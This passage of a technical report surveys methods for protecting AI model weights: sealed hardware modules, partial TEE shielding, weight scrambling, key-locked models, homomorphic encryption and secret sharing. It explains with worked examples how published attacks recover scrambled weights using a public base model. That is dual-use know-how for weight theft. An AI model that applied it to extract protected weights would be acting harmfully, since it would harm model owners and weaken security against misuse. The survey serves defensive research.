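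CloakLM does not encrypt anything, and describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Each 2-megabyte page still holds about a million 16-bit weights in their original order. The tested attacks mostly failed because they were designed for an orderly layout. An attack that sorted the pages by statistical similarity would be a harder test. The evidence on tapping the link to the GPU is also thin, because the researchers only simulated that attack on a small image classifier.

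The larger limitation is that CloakLM depends on the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers being trustworthy. Anyone who controls these can read the table that records where each page went and use it to reassemble the model. CloakLM could therefore add protection in a rented data center against a neighboring machine or a technician with a probe, but it offers little at a customer's site, where the customer controls both the software and the hardware.

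### The secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware designed for this threat from the start: a sealed device, called a secure weight module, that would do all the computation on the weights itself. Banks and cloud companies keep encryption keys in similar hardware modules, but those contain fairly simple circuits, while a secure weight module would need something close to a full GPU.

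The most important difference from a TEE is the interface. A protected server runs an operating system, drivers and serving software, and the agenda estimates that even the best TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. It would accept a short list of commands for running a model, and its hardware would have no instruction for reading out the weights. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible in such a simple device, which is impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

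Inside the module, the designers would divide the memory into a write-once store for the weights and a working memory for prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections would let the arithmetic circuits use the weights but would provide no path for copying them into the working memory. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations and raise an alarm if it did not.

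The casing would have to resist people who own the device and have time to work on it. If sensors detected an attempt to open it, the module would erase its secrets. The module would also have to hide the electrical and electromagnetic signals from which a skilled attacker can infer what a chip is computing. The US standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, covers tamper resistance but was not written with attacks by leading states in mind, so the agenda calls for stricter requirements.

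These measures address the weakness behind TEE.fail, provided that the weights and keys never cross an exposed link. That will be difficult for models that need several chips. A single module would have to enclose all the chips, or the modules would have to encrypt the links between them so that the same data does not produce the same ciphertext each time.

The agenda sets a target of less than a 10% loss of speed. It says the main difficulty is expected to be designing a fast enough accelerator, rather than the security features. Its estimate for tamper resistance against states, from leading firms in the field, is 18 months to 4 years. Counting from the agenda's publication in July 2026, that would mean between early 2028 and mid-2030. The complete module, with an accelerator inside, is "likely several years away". Those dates fit poorly with the task force's goal that AI companies be able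 to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The module would probably do better than a TEE at a customer's site, because it is designed on the assumption that the customer is hostile. But no one has built it yet, and TEEs also looked stronger before researchers spent years attacking them. The module would need updates and new keys, and each update mechanism would give attackers another target. According to the agenda, it may also never work with all existing AI software, and is meant for the most sensitive uses.

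Even a perfect module could not stop an attacker from distilling the model from its answers. The agenda suggests making this harder by returning less detail, withholding the model's written reasoning, adding noise or watching for suspicious patterns of questions. According to the agenda, nobody has yet worked out an interface for AI models that is as provably safe as those for encryption keys.

The module would also protect only the copies inside it. It would run finished models, but training constantly changes the weights and researchers need to examine them, so checkpoints and research copies would remain on other servers, where a thief could still try to steal them.

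## Is it enough to protect or scramble only part of a model?

Phones, cars and many customers' servers have no confidential GPU. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that mature support exists mainly on NVIDIA's recent server chips. Many of these devices do have a TEE in the main processor, but it is small and slow. On phones with TrustZone, Arm's TEE, protected programs typically get about 10 megabytes of memory, according to Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*. A language model with one billion one-byte weights needs 1,000 megabytes. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) report in *No Privacy Left Outside* that running a whole neural network inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower.

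Developers have therefore tried to protect only part of the model. They encrypt or shield the most important weights, scramble the weights before an ordinary GPU uses them, or build a lock into the model. Researchers have broken most of the published shielding and scrambling schemes they tested, usually using a public model that resembles the protected one.

### Shielding the most important weights

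If an owner encrypts only some of a model's tensors, as CryptoTensors allows, someone who steals the file without the key can still read the others. The protection then depends on how hard the encrypted tensors are to replace. The user's device has to decrypt these tensors to run the model, so designers keep them in the TEE and let the GPU compute with the rest.

Many owners start from a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker can copy the exposed weights, fill the gaps with the public model's values, and train the result on a small number of the protected model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, using fewer queries than 1% of the training data. For a model called ResNet18 that sorts small photographs into 100 categories, the stolen copies were this accurate:

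| What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% |
| The last layer | 70.1% |
| The first four layers | 78.0% |
| The 1% of weights with the largest values | 74.8% |
| A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 79.3% |
| The whole model | 15.4% |

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, stolen copies of models with these four kinds of partial shielding were on average 3.8 to 4.0 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model. With no protection, they were 4.3 times as accurate. The ratios are high partly because the attacker made so few queries, and with more queries an attacker would also do better against a fully shielded model.

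Shielding more of the model helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how much is enough. When they shielded the last layers of another classifier, AlexNet, protecting it required the TEE to do all the computation on two datasets but only 39% on two others. An owner could find the right amount only by attacking the model repeatedly. Choosing what to shield is probably even harder for language models. *SecureInfer* (2025) explains that the usual criteria, such as layer depth or weight size, come from image models, while language models spread sensitive information across many layers.

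Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to owners splitting the model after training, when private data has already changed the weights they expose. Their alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before training. The public model stays unchanged on the GPU, while the owner trains small additional parts on the private data and keeps all of them in the TEE. TEESlice had less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial methods and did not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues equate its protection with shielding the whole model, which is slightly generous, since stolen copies were still 1.23 times as accurate on average as those made when the whole model was shielded.

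In language models, the equivalent is LoRA adapters, small tables of added weights that developers train while leaving the original weights fixed. According to *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeping every adapter in the TEE causes too much traffic between the TEE and the rest of the device. Their system shields only the most sensitive adapters and moves the others to the GPU. That saves time, but the owner again has to judge which privately trained weights are safe to expose.

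### Scrambling weights for an ordinary GPU

Scrambling lets the GPU do all the large multiplications without receiving the true weights. The TEE alters the weights before it hands them over, then corrects each result. Suppose one layer has the weights

W = [3 1; 4 2],

where the semicolon separates the two rows, and the input is x = (1, 2). The correct output is

xW = (1×3 + 2×4, 1×1 + 2×2) = (11, 5).

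The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 10, then swaps them. The GPU receives

W′ = [10 6; 20 8]

and computes xW′ = (50, 22). The TEE swaps the two results back to (22, 50), divides them by 2 and 10, and gets (11, 5). In a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, the GPU would do nearly 17 million multiplications per token and the TEE only 4,096 divisions.

An attacker who controls the GPU can read W′ but does not know the order of the columns or the scaling factors. However, scaling a column does not change the ratio between its numbers. The second number is 2 times the first in the column (10, 20) and 1.33 times the first in (6, 8). If the owner fine-tuned a public model with columns (3.1, 4.0) and (0.9, 2.0), whose ratios are 1.29 and 2.22, the attacker can match (6, 8) to the first public column and (10, 20) to the second. Shrinking each to the length of its public counterpart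 gives (3.04, 4.05) and (0.98, 1.96), which are close to the private columns (3, 4) and (1, 2). Real columns contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so false matches are much less likely.

Wang, Dong and colleagues introduced this attack, ArrowMatch, in *Game of Arrows* (2025), along with a defense called ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak also changes each column's direction. It turns a column w into

p × w + q × v,

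where v is a secret column that all the others share, and p and q differ from column to column. To correct the results, the TEE multiplies the input by v once and subtracts the right multiple from each output. On an Intel processor with SGX, ArrowCloak had 2.83 times less overhead than running the whole model in the TEE. It reduced ArrowMatch to almost the level of an attacker who has no access to the weights.

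### How researchers broke the stronger scrambling

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. Every column contains some multiple of v, so their attack can find the direction of v by analyzing all the columns together with singular value decomposition, a standard method for identifying the dominant directions in a table of numbers. The attack then removes that direction from both the scrambled and the public columns, matches them as before, and estimates p and q for each column.

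The attacker needs only the public model and the scrambled weights, not queries or training data. In six tests, Liu and colleagues matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The accuracy of the recovered classifiers was within 1.6 percentage points of that of the originals. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem behind many modern encryption methods. To prove this, they needed to show that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to resemble the Learning with Errors equation.

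An owner could use many secret directions instead of one, but the TEE then has more to correct. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base with a task that has two possible answers, judging whether a film review is positive or negative. They calculated the TEE's work as a share of what it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself:

| Secret directions | Recovered model agrees with the original | TEE's arithmetic |
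|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the recovered model agrees with the original about half the time, as expected by chance, but using the GPU no longer reduces the amount of arithmetic the TEE has to do.

A second attack, Collapse, suggests that the problem extends well beyond ArrowCloak. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show that seven published schemes combine four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a mask built from a few directions. They tested Collapse on five of these schemes and on a combination of all four operations. The stolen copies averaged 90.0 to 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected models and 62.5% for an attacker who had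 only the public model and the same small dataset. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and each result came from a single run.

One of the five schemes was LoRO, which Xiong, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025 to fix weaknesses in earlier scrambling. They reported that it reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to 0.94 times the baseline, while earlier methods allowed at least 3.37 times. It made the model only 1.49 times slower, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. But against Collapse, copies stolen from models scrambled with LoRO were 90.6% accurate.

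Some schemes, including LoRO and ArrowCloak, change the scrambling regularly. Replacing a key normally limits what an attacker can learn, but here each change exposes another scrambled version of the same weights. Collapse compares four versions to separate the mask from the weights. Reusing secrets is also risky. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on systems that save time by drawing on a fixed set of secret noise.

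Zhou and colleagues propose a defense that mixes several columns together and several rows together. Against it, Collapse did only as well, on average, as an attacker without the exposed weights. But ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was built to stop, and Zhou and colleagues tested their defense only against the existing version of Collapse. They do not claim that it would stop an attack designed to defeat it.

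Speed also remains a problem. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one of BERT-base's 12 blocks took about 0.9 seconds to process 768 tokens with the new defense. The GPU's calculations took 5 milliseconds, and the rest of the time went into scrambling, moving data and correcting results. The prototype ran in Python, so better software would probably be much faster. More generally, Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* (2026) that schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the TEE so often, while the efficient ones are insecure.

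### Models that need a secret key

A locked model can run on any suitable computer but gives useless answers without a secret key. In some designs, the owner trains the model on inputs altered with the key, so that it fails on ordinary inputs. In others, the owner changes or removes a few influential weights and keeps a list of their correct values, which serves as the key in place of an encryption key.

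Fine-tuning can undo such a lock because training repairs the damaged model. An owner who updates a locked model can therefore unlock it by accident. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested three earlier locks on an image classifier that they first trained on handwritten digits and then updated to recognize 100 kinds of object. After the update, the model was 76 to 87% accurate without the key and 87% accurate with it.

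Their own method, ADALOC, from November 2025, is meant to keep the lock working through updates:

1. The owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and takes the top 5% as the key.
2. The owner replaces those weights with zeros in the copy that users receive.
3. An authorized device writes the correct values back to run the model.
4. When updating the model, the owner trains only the key weights, and so has to send out only a new key.

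After the same update, the classifier was 88.9% accurate with the key. Without it, accuracy was 1.02%, about the same as guessing among 100 categories. Training only the key weights usually worked about as well as training all the model's weights. The largest loss was on judging the sentiment of tweets, where one language model's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 66.2%.

The evidence that attackers cannot remove the lock is weaker. Wang, Ma and colleagues gave an attacker 20% of the training data and let them fine-tune the locked model. Accuracy reached only 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training pictures of clothing in ten categories. But 20% of that set is 12,000 labeled pictures, enough to train a simple classifier from scratch to more than 80% accuracy. The test shows that fine-tuning is a poor way to repair the locked model, but it doesn't show that an attacker with that much data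 would fail.

An attacker's obvious next step would be to replace the zeros with weights from a public base model. If the owner started from that model and trained only the key, the attacker would recover only the public model, because the key is the missing 5% of weights and holds all the private training. But if the owner had already trained every weight on private data, the other 95% would be exposed, much as the unshielded weights are when a TEE shields only the largest ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues did not analyze attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key, and they tested only classifiers, not models that generate text.

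### The secret ends up on the attacker's machine

To run the model properly, a device needs the missing tensors, the instructions for correcting scrambled results, or the key that unlocks it. If any of these is in ordinary memory, whoever controls the device can copy it. For example, writing ADALOC's key back into ordinary memory restores a complete model that works anywhere.

The alternative is to keep the secret in a TEE. For a model with one billion one-byte weights, ADALOC's key would take up about 50 megabytes, five times what TrustZone typically offers. The TEE would also have to do the key's share of the computation. The protection would still depend on the TEE being secure. Zhang, Liu, Zhou and their colleagues all assume that attackers cannot break into it, but TEE.fail has made that assumption harder to defend for servers in a customer's possession.

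Shevlane (2022) makes a broader version of this objection in *Structured Access*. A user with a local copy can try to modify or reverse engineer it, while a cloud service gives the user no copy and lets the developer withdraw access. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. Microsoft researchers therefore published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes for that code online. Fine-tuned models have a similar weakness, since a public base model can supply a good substitute for the missing weights.

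### When is partial protection worthwhile?

*MirageNet* (2026) argues that scrambling makes theft more expensive because attackers have to imitate the model's answers instead. This is true of someone who simply copies the weights. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, copies built directly from the scrambled weights were only about 40% accurate, worse than copies built from the public model. But someone who uses one of the published attacks can skip the imitation, and the attack takes little skill once a working tool circulates.

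Scrambling is therefore reasonable when the alternative is to ship readable weights and the owner mainly wants to stop casual copying. It suits a model that will soon be out of date, or one supplied to business customers who would risk a lawsuit by stealing it. It is a poor choice for a model whose theft could be dangerous, because one successful attacker can give the recovered weights to everyone else.

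Partial protection may also work better for a model trained privately from scratch. The attacks by Zhang, Liu, Zhou and their colleagues rely on a similar public model, so their success rates do not apply where no such model exists. If an earlier version of the private model leaked, attackers could use that instead.

Fine-tuned versions of public models are the hardest case because the attacker already has most of what the owner has. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the public model helps the attacker put scrambled columns back in order and estimate the hidden weights. The owner's changes are also spread across the whole model, so hiding a small set of weights would not be enough.

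But these owners also have the best alternative, which is to leave the public weights unchanged, train a small private part and keep all of that part in the TEE, as TEESlice does. They have to choose this design before training, and an owner who has already fine-tuned every weight would need to train again.

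## Can a model run while its weights or inputs stay encrypted throughout?

Confidential computing and scrambling both leave readable weights either on a GPU or inside a processor's TEE. Two kinds of cryptography can avoid this. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation splits every number into pieces that are meaningless on their own, and several computers each hold one piece and calculate on them together. In 2026, researchers used homomorphic encryption to run an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted prompt in about 20 seconds. But the fastest systems encrypt only the user's text and leave the weights readable on the server.

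### How CKKS calculates on encrypted numbers

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme from 2017 that bears its four inventors' initials. CKKS works with whole numbers, so the user's software first multiplies each value by a scaling factor and rounds it. To encrypt the resulting number m, the software picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

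b = m + e − a × s (mod Q).

Here s is the secret key, Q is a very large number called the modulus, and "mod Q" means the remainder after dividing by Q. The encrypted value is the pair (a, b). Anyone with s can calculate b + a × s = m + e, which is very close to m, but b looks random to everyone else. Adding two pairs gives a pair that decrypts to the sum of the two messages, and a longer procedure gives a pair that decrypts to their product.

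Errors grow when the server multiplies. Suppose the scaling factor is 100, so 1.5 becomes 150 and 2.25 becomes 225, and each encrypted value is too high by 1. The product is 151 × 226 = 34,126. Dividing by 100 to restore the scale gives about 341, which represents 3.41. The correct answer is 3.375, so an error of 0.01 in each factor has become an error of nearly 0.04. Real systems use much larger scaling factors, such as 2⁴⁰, so the errors start much smaller.

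Each of these divisions also shrinks the modulus, which can shrink only so many times. A ciphertext therefore has a fixed number of "levels", and each successive multiplication uses one. When they run out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. In effect, it runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a ciphertext with the same message and more levels. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that leave 13 levels after a bootstrap. One bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an H100 GPU, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

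Encrypting numbers one at a time would be very wasteful. In practice, a, b and s are polynomials with 65,536 coefficients, and one ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers in separate slots. The server adds or multiplies all the slots at once. It can also rotate them, which moves every number along by the same distance. Even a full ciphertext is large. With the settings that Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, chose, it takes up as much as

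2 polynomials × 65,536 coefficients × 1,446 bits ≈ 24 megabytes,

about 360 times the space that the same numbers need in a 16-bit format.

CKKS has no built-in matrix multiplication, so the server assembles it from rotations. Take the matrix and input

A = [2 1; 3 5], x = (4, 1),

for which the correct result is (2×4 + 1×1, 3×4 + 5×1) = (9, 17). The server multiplies the main diagonal (2, 5) by x, slot by slot, and gets (8, 5). It then rotates x to (1, 4), multiplies that by the other diagonal (1, 3), and gets (1, 12). The sum is (9, 17). A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 such diagonals. A newer scheme called GL multiplies matrices directly, but Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Terrazzo*, found that a straightforward GPU version would need terabytes of memory even for small language models.

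### Approximating softmax, GELU and normalization

CKKS can only add and multiply, but a transformer also needs exponentials, division and square roots. These operations occur in softmax (which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1), activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, and normalization (which divides numbers by their typical size). Developers replace these functions with polynomials.

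A polynomial approximation is accurate only over a limited range. SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, is x ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), and near zero it is close to x/2 + x²/4. At x = 0.5 the polynomial gives 0.313 and SiLU gives 0.311, but at x = 4 they give 6 and 3.93. A wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial, which uses more multiplications and levels.

Language models make this harder because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest, and the polynomial has to cover them too. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in two ways, neither of which needs retraining. It puts extra tokens before the prompt to keep later values in a smaller range, and rotates the model's internal coordinates to spread a large value over many smaller ones.

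A common method for softmax starts with scores small enough for a simple polynomial to approximate it, then repeatedly squares the resulting shares and rescales them to add up to 1. Each round has the same effect as doubling the scores. For example, shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 when squared, then about 0.69 and 0.31 when rescaled.

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the ranges for the model's internal values by measuring those values on sample text and adding a 20% margin. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee every input will stay within range. A server cannot see whether an encrypted value has left its range, so an unusual or hostile prompt could produce a wrong answer without warning.

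### Multiplying with secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a number into random pieces that add up to it. Each party holds one piece and learns nothing from it alone. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own pieces. Multiplication is harder, because

(w₁ + w₂) × (x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂,

and the two middle terms combine pieces that different parties hold.

The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which *SecureRouter* (2026) uses to choose among models of different sizes. A triple is three numbers a, b and c, with c = a × b, that the parties receive beforehand as secret shares. Suppose they want to multiply a weight w = 7 by an input x = 5, and their triple is a = 3, b = 4, c = 12.

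| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 20 | −13 | 7 |
| x | −6 | 11 | 5 |
| a | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| w − a | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| x − b | −7 | 8 | 1 |

The parties exchange only their pieces of the last two rows, so both learn that w − a = 4 and x − b = 1. Since neither knows a or b, this does not reveal w or x. The product is

w × x = c + 4 × b + 1 × a + 4 × 1 = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

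Party 1 computes 5 + 4×1 + 10 + 4 = 23 from its own pieces and Party 2 computes 7 + 4×3 − 7 = 12, so they now hold shares of 35. Only one of them adds the final 4. Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large number, which makes each piece look completely random. The parties need a fresh triple for each pair of secrets. If they reused a for another weight, the two revealed differences would show how far apart the weights are.

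### How much communication does a transformer layer need?

One layer of Llama-3-8B has about 218 million weights, and each is used in one multiplication per token. If the parties handled every multiplication separately, each party would send two numbers per multiplication. At 8 bytes per number, that is 3.5 gigabytes per token for each layer, or about 112 gigabytes for all 32 layers.

Triples made of whole matrices greatly reduce this communication. The parties reveal the masked weights once, when they load the model, and afterwards exchange only the masked inputs to each matrix. Those inputs come to 4,096 + 4,096 + 4,096 + 14,336 = 26,624 numbers per layer, or about 7 megabytes per token for the whole model. The attention scores, softmax and other functions add to that total, and someone still has to prepare a new triple for every token.

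Waiting for messages is a bigger problem than the volume of data sent. Even leaving out softmax, SiLU and normalization, each layer contains seven multiplications that must run in sequence, so a token needs at least 7 × 32 = 224 exchanges across 32 layers. At 10 milliseconds each, the parties would spend 2.2 seconds per token waiting. Putting the machines in one building would cut the wait to a fraction of a second, but it would also make it easier for one intruder or one court order to reach all of them.

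The remaining functions need further exchanges, and *FuseFSS* (2026) points out that fast systems usually rely on a separate protocol designed for each function. Jayashankar and colleagues report that BOLT, which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, took 91 seconds to run the small language model BERT-base on 128 tokens, even over a local network.

Zama's *Inference* describes a design in which the user's computer handles the functions that are difficult to compute on encrypted data. The server multiplies encrypted inputs by the weights, and the user decrypts each result, applies attention and the activation functions, and sends the next encrypted input. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the user and server exchange about 18 megabytes per token. This design would protect secret weights poorly, because the user sees the input and output of every matrix and, after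 a few thousand tokens, could recover most of the weights by solving linear equations.

### What is hidden from whom?

| Design | Who can read the prompt | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the prompt | User | Server |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | User, and the operator or model owner | Model owner |
| Secret sharing between user and server | User | Server |
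| Secret sharing among independent servers | User | Model owner |

The first design is by far the most common for homomorphic encryption. It leaves the weights readable on the server, so it does not protect them from a thief who breaks in. Fan and colleagues state explicitly that they do not protect the weights. According to *HE-Guardrail* (2026), some frameworks also aim to hide the weights from the user, but this does not protect them from someone who breaks into the server.

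Hiding prompts can make a model harder to guard, because a provider that cannot read them cannot look for signs of distillation or misuse in the usual way. To counter jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, *HE-Guardrail* proposes a filter that also runs under encryption.

A model owner could instead encrypt the weights and give them to an untrusted operator. The answers would be encrypted under the owner's key, so the owner would have to help decrypt every one. According to Park and colleagues, multiplying two encrypted matrices takes much more computation than multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one, so the calculation would also be slower.

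Storage would be another obstacle. Even unencrypted weights must be converted into polynomials before they can multiply a ciphertext. Jayashankar and colleagues found that this expanded Llama-3-8B's weights from about 16 gigabytes to 112 terabytes, which they compressed to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repetition in the polynomials. Encrypted weights look random, so this compression would not work on them. They would take up nearly 6 terabytes even if packed as tightly as possible into 24-megabyte ciphertexts.

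In theory, secret sharing among independent servers protects the weights best. A thief who breaks into one server gets only random numbers and must break into another to recover the weights. This protection fails if the operators collude, and it does not cover the owner's original copy.

Neither method prevents distillation, and both usually assume that everyone follows the protocol. CKKS does not prove that the server ran the right model or calculated correctly. A server that obtains decrypted results may also be able to work out the secret key from the small errors they contain, so users have to be careful with those results.

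### The fastest systems

The table lists leading results for homomorphic encryption, including those from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose software automatically determines how to divide the work among GPUs. In all of these results, the server holds readable weights.

| System | Model | Encrypted input | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s for the prompt |
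| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 8 H100 | 25.3 s for the prompt |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 8 B200 | 43 s for the prompt |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s for the prompt |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s for the prompt, 33 s per new token |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Whole prompt | 1 H100 | 4,630 s for the prompt, 544 s per new token |

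A later version of Park and colleagues' system took slightly less time, 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, according to You and colleagues. The figures for Llama-2-7B are estimates, because Park and colleagues timed one layer and multiplied by 32.

Encrypted inference has become faster quickly. Around 2023, the multi-party system PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. At the end of 2025, Jayashankar and colleagues processed an encrypted Llama-3-8B prompt in 295 seconds on eight H100s. They reduced this to 62 seconds by September 2026, and in November You and colleagues reached 25.3 seconds, also on eight H100s, nearly 12 times faster than a year before. For BERT-base, the time on one A100 fell from 602 seconds in 2025 to 24.6 seconds. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues called homomorphic encryption impractical because a model about the size of BERT-base took several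 minutes.

Much of the gain came from organizing the computation better. When Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier method to Llama-3-8B, preparing the weights as polynomials took 64% of the time spent on matrix multiplication, so they changed the layout to use each prepared weight more often. That made the whole model 4.5 times faster. In *MOAI* (2026), multiplying by the weights took about 18 of the 24 seconds one layer needed for a single token, and bootstrapping took about 3.

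Encryption has reduced accuracy only slightly in tests so far. With BERT-base, Jayashankar et al. got 69.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as without encryption. You et al. measured a relative error of 0.035% in the final internal values of Llama-3-8B. In *SoK*, a survey of 20 systems based on CKKS, Al Badawi, Alexandru et al. (2026) conclude that good approximations preserve accuracy in models up to that size. But only a fifth of the implementations they surveyed run an unmodified standard model with the whole prompt encrypted. Short prompts are also an easier test than long generated texts, in which one wrong token can affect all the later ones.

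### Generating text under encryption

Processing a prompt yields only the first token of the answer. To continue, most systems send encrypted scores back to the user, who decrypts them, picks the next token and returns it in encrypted form. *Cachemir* (2026) saves work by keeping an encrypted key-value cache, but it also takes each new token from outside the encrypted calculation.

Kanpak and Unat built the first system that generates text with CKKS on a GPU server while the user is offline. The server computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. It multiplies this list by the table of token representations and feeds the result back into the model, without decrypting the token. A cache reduced bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072. Leaving the choice of token to the user would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time and required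 the user to stay online for 4.7 hours to get 16 tokens.

Better software could probably cut their times a great deal. The 1,072 bootstraps take about 395 of the 544 seconds per token, at 368 milliseconds each. Jayashankar and colleagues ran a bootstrap in 19.5 milliseconds on an H100, and at that speed a token would take about 170 seconds. This is a rough estimate because the two systems use different encryption settings.

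### How large is the remaining gap?

Without encryption, one H100 processes a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in about 0.03 seconds, according to Jayashankar et al. With encryption, You et al. needed 94.5 seconds on one H100, about 3,000 times as long. In May 2026, Al Badawi et al. put the general gap between encrypted and unencrypted computation at roughly four orders of magnitude.

Encrypted text generation is further behind. Llama-2-7B takes up about 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and an RTX 4090 reads about 1 terabyte per second from memory, so one such GPU could produce an unencrypted token in roughly 14 milliseconds. Park and colleagues' encrypted method takes 33 seconds per token, about 2,400 times as long, and runs on eight GPUs, so it uses about 19,000 times as much GPU time. An answer of 500 tokens would take 4.6 hours instead of 7 seconds. The actual difference in GPU time is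 larger still, because an ordinary server answers many users at once. Well-configured confidential GPUs, by comparison, lose a few percent of their speed.

The largest models would add a further difficulty. Models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro use only a small share of their weights for each token, and which ones they use depends on the text. A server that must not learn anything about the text would have to use all of them, about 33 times as many for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

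Specialized chips would narrow the gap but not close it. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their software on eight B200 GPUs with three published chip designs, whose speeds come from simulations. The software matched CraterLake and came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK and 4.4 of Cinnamon. These designs also cannot run models that exceed their memory, which rules out Llama-3-8B. The chip company Cornami (2025) and the startup DESILO announced an encrypted language model with "real-world speed and accuracy", but this is a vendor's claim, not a benchmark.

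Encrypted prompts are therefore practical mainly for small models and users who can wait for results. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest non-urgent tasks, such as estimating disease risk from genetic data or searching a law firm's documents. Neither method is a realistic defense for a leading model's weights today.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that they informed the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. According to Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics but affect neither NIST's encryption standards, which include AES,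 nor the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

CKKS relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a signature scheme based on a different lattice problem from CKKS, and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. No public information connects the weaknesses mentioned in the December statement to AES-GCM, CKKS or secret sharing.

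## How can weights be guarded against people and programs that are allowed to use them?

Encryption keeps weights from people without a key, but an AI company's own staff and software work with decrypted weights every day. Someone who steals one of their accounts, or bribes its owner, gets the same access. Companies therefore restrict what each person or program can do with the weights and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

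### Who needs access?

Training a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. Engineers restart training from checkpoints after hardware failures. Researchers fine-tune checkpoints and study how they work internally. Automated jobs test each new version, and other software copies the finished model to the servers that run it.

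Each additional person with access to the weights is another possible source of a leak, and a larger group makes that source harder to find, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). *AI Security Priorities* cites North Korean operatives who got US technology jobs under stolen identities and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. It recommends that AI companies adapt government-style vetting, which repeatedly checks people's finances and foreign contacts. Vetting makes a company less likely to hire a thief, but it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen account.

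### Using a model without being able to copy it

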